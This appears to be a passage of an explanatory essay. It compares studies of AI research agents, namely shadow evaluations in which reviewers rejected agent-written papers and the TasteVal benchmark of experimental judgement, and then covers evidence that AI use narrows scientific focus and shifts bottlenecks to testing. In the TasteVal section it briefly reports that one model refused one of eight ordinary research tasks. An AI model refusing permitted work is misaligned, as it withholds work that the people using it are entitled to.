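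Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use a reliable AI reviewer to train better research agents, which would give these decisions a score after all. They can't tell whether the self-reviewer was reliable, because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

A second run on the alarm question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, had similar problems. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and began testing its best candidate on a larger scale only after most of the money was gone. However, it found a real dataset that had changed over time or between settings, while the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

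### How far to trust the two rejections

Two papers are a very small sample. At a conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions, the chance that two randomly chosen human-written papers are both rejected is 0.75² ≈ 0.56. The scores are more informative than the rejections because they show that neither paper came close to acceptance.

The reviewers may also have favored their own answers. One said in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", although the research question had not fully spelled out that point. The other agreed that the signals the agent had tested don't work, but objected to the agent concluding from a few failed signals that none could work. That conclusion is a clear error of reasoning, whatever approach the reviewer preferred.

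Some members of the team were already known for arguing that AI systems are unlikely to improve themselves into a runaway superintelligence soon. The team acknowledges that this view could have affected how they designed and interpreted the study. They released the reviews and many of the logs. Before the experiment, they also surveyed twelve collaborators, whose median estimate was a 30 percent chance of at least a weak acceptance.

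The study also did not have people attempt the same questions in six days with the same budget. The original authors had months and used far more computing power. The agents had to submit a paper and could not just report that the work had failed, which may have encouraged the negative-result papers. Newer models have since surpassed both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### TasteVal: measuring judgement about experiments

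Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) reached a much more favorable result in *TasteVal*. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* leaves out the choice of problem and measures the other two abilities on eight open-ended AI research tasks.

The tasks are secret, but a published example from outside the benchmark shows what they are like. The researcher must choose 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A small language model trained on the selection should predict unseen text as accurately as possible. There are many ways to filter, mix and order the pages, and only experiments can show which work.

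To separate judgement from programming skill, a fixed AI programmer writes and runs all the code. The researcher, whether a person or a model, describes each experiment, reads the report and decides what to try next. Each attempt can use 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor over up to 120 hours. At least two of the 24 recruited experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison:

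compute multiplier = expert's computing hours / model's computing hours,

where both figures are the time needed to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. It refused to work on one of the eight tasks, but its multiplier is almost the same (2.25) when every participant is scored on the other seven. The experts had no AI help in designing experiments, and each task's standard typically came from about three people.

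The multiplier measures how efficiently a model uses experiments, and a model twice as efficient may not get a much better final result. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 14.6 months.

Models were still worse than experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The agents in the shadow evaluations also trusted small tests too readily.

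Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI judge search the literature for the ideas behind 540 of the models' final submissions. It found no submission with a newly invented component. The experts' submissions had none either. Of these, 72 percent combined known components, 20 percent followed an existing recipe and 8 percent modified a component. This supports the argument that good research often recombines what is already known. It could also mean that 40 hours of computing on a fixed problem gives little opportunity to invent something new.

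### Why both studies can be right

Both studies tested Claude Opus 4.8. Its multiplier on TasteVal was 0.84, close to the best experts', though the interval was wide (0.45 to 1.78). It did about as well when it also wrote its own code. It also wrote the two papers that reviewers rejected in Kirgis and colleagues' study, so progress between model generations can't explain the whole difference in results. What each study holds fixed is a better explanation.

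| | Shadow evaluations | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question? | The authors of the unpublished paper | The benchmark's designers |
| Who defines progress? | The agent | The designers, through a score |
| Who supplies the main data? | The agent finds or creates them | The designers |
| Who writes the code? | The agent | A fixed AI programmer |
| Who judges the result? | An author of the unpublished paper | A program, using held-out data |
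| What is the human standard? | A good conference paper | Experts with the same computing budget |

In TasteVal, a researcher who designs a poor experiment usually finds out from the score, which typically takes under ten minutes to compute. In the shadow evaluations, an agent that chose a poor dataset could get a clean result and conclude that it had answered the question. It had to recognize without a score that the dataset was unsuitable for answering it.

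To test the effect of removing the score, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation data and the scoring method on four tasks, and told the models only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the comparison disadvantaged the models because the experts had worked with the score.

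If the result holds, about half of the models' measured efficiency depended on someone else having defined progress. The remaining half suggests that the models keep some judgement without a score. They usually built their own tests, and Claude Opus 5 often chose public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, and its tests often predicted the hidden score poorly. Newer models may therefore be better at defining progress, at least when the task description still makes the goal fairly clear.

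Neither study let the agent choose the question. Li and colleagues allowed this in AutoBenchmark, and the resulting test was too easy, but that was a single run. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the ability to choose problems may improve more slowly than the skills they measured.

### If effort follows what can be scored

Even if agents can do only checkable work, scientists could do the rest, but money and attention may move toward the questions agents can handle. MICDE's proposed list, for example, excludes problems with no plausible way to verify an answer and those that need new experiments or observations. These exclusions are sensible for a list of problems to give to AI systems, but a funder who treated it as a list of the most important problems would overlook much of science.

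Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyzed 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), these sessions show that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, not on the problems they call hardest. People still seem to make most of the final choices about what to study. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT and found that they often asked it to suggest directions but typically supplied the specific research question themselves.

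#### Evidence that AI research covers less ground

The largest study of the effect on research topics appeared in *Nature*. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, examined 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025 and identified about 311,000 that used AI methods. They turned each paper into an embedding, drew samples of AI papers and other papers, and measured how much ground each sample covered:

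knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖,

the distance from the center of the sample, c, to the paper farthest from it. The median extent was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers, and the difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields.

Engagement among papers that cited the same AI paper was also 22 percent lower than among papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as many groups working separately on the same popular problems. Individual scientists have little reason to avoid these problems, since those who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't.

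AI use was more common on topics with plentiful data and was almost unrelated to a topic's funding priority or earlier impact. This fits the concern that effort goes to what can be measured, because plentiful data makes a good score much easier to build, though it is not itself a score.

Hao and colleagues compared AI papers, which were only 0.75 percent of the total, with other papers, so their study does not show that science as a whole has narrowed. They could not establish that AI caused the difference. Most of their evidence also comes from older methods, and they describe their analysis of the period since large language models as preliminary.

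But a scored task can also widen research if its result makes neglected questions easier to study. The developers of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins, competed in a contest that scored predictions against structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that after AlphaFold's predictions became available in 2021, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure increased by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins that already had one. They found no similar shift in early drug development.

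*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also found that papers using AI were more novel on average, both in how they combined existing knowledge and in what they studied. The benefits depended on how researchers used AI, and were strong when they adapted it to their own field instead of importing it as a ready-made tool. Papers can each be more novel by these measures and still cover less ground together, because many groups may move in the same new direction.

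#### The bottleneck moves to testing

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and that they put most of that time back into research. But nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026). The scientists also said they spent substantial time verifying AI output, and reported "a tilt toward safer questions".

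These are the scientists' own estimates, and a longer backlog could mean that they have more good ideas to choose from. But one would expect this pattern if AI speeds up reading, analysis and coding more than it speeds up experiments. Codreanu told Gamble that discovery is still held back by tasks AI may not yet do well.

Even reading AI output can become a bottleneck. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) followed three teams working under time pressure, and all three said they couldn't keep up with what the AI produced. The teams logged 33 AI interactions but recorded a decision on only six. Some decisions may be missing because people were too busy to log them.

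*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that disciplines will speed up at different rates, depending on how well they can remove their bottlenecks. It suggests that experts could use their tacit knowledge of the laboratory to discard weak AI proposals before anyone tests them. The tacit knowledge Polanyi described would become more valuable as agents produce more ideas, because testing a weak one uses up scarce laboratory time.

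### What would decide between the two cases

Evaluators could repeat the shadow evaluations as models improve on tests such as TasteVal. If splitting research loses something essential, scores on the parts should keep rising while experts keep rejecting the papers for the same reasons. Otherwise, agents that score better on the parts should also write papers that experts accept. The multiplier would grow 16-fold in a year at its recent pace, so a lack of progress on whole papers would be hard to dismiss.

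This would take many more than two papers. An agent with a true acceptance chance of 30 percent per paper would have two out of two papers rejected about half the time (0.7² = 0.49), but 20 out of 20 rejected less than once in a thousand attempts (0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008). Other researchers should attempt the same questions with the same time and budget, and the reviewers should not know who wrote which paper.

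Testing the choice of question requires a different experiment. Agents and scientists in the same field could each propose questions, and evaluators could then assign each question at random to an agent or a scientist to carry out:

| | A scientist does the research | An agent does the research |
|---|---|---|
| A scientist chose the question | Usual human research | Tests the agent's execution |
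| An agent chose the question | Tests the agent's choice | Tests both together |

If questions chosen by agents led to less important results even when scientists did the research, then agents could do well on assigned tasks and still lack something that matters for discovery. If the two sets of questions did equally well, the argument from tacit knowledge would be much weaker. Reviewers could make an initial judgment of the results, but if Kuhn is right that discoveries can change the standards for judging research, some of the best work would look weak at first. The experiment would therefore also need to track which results other researchers were still building on several years later.

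To see the effect on science as a whole, one could study what researchers do when a check becomes much easier. Hill and Stein's comparison of proteins with and without known structures is a model for this. If a field gets a fast, reliable score for some of its questions, one could track how many people and how much money go to the questions that still lack one. A steady decline compared with similar fields would support the concern about narrowing, while growth would suggest that scientists were using the time saved to work on what agents couldn't.
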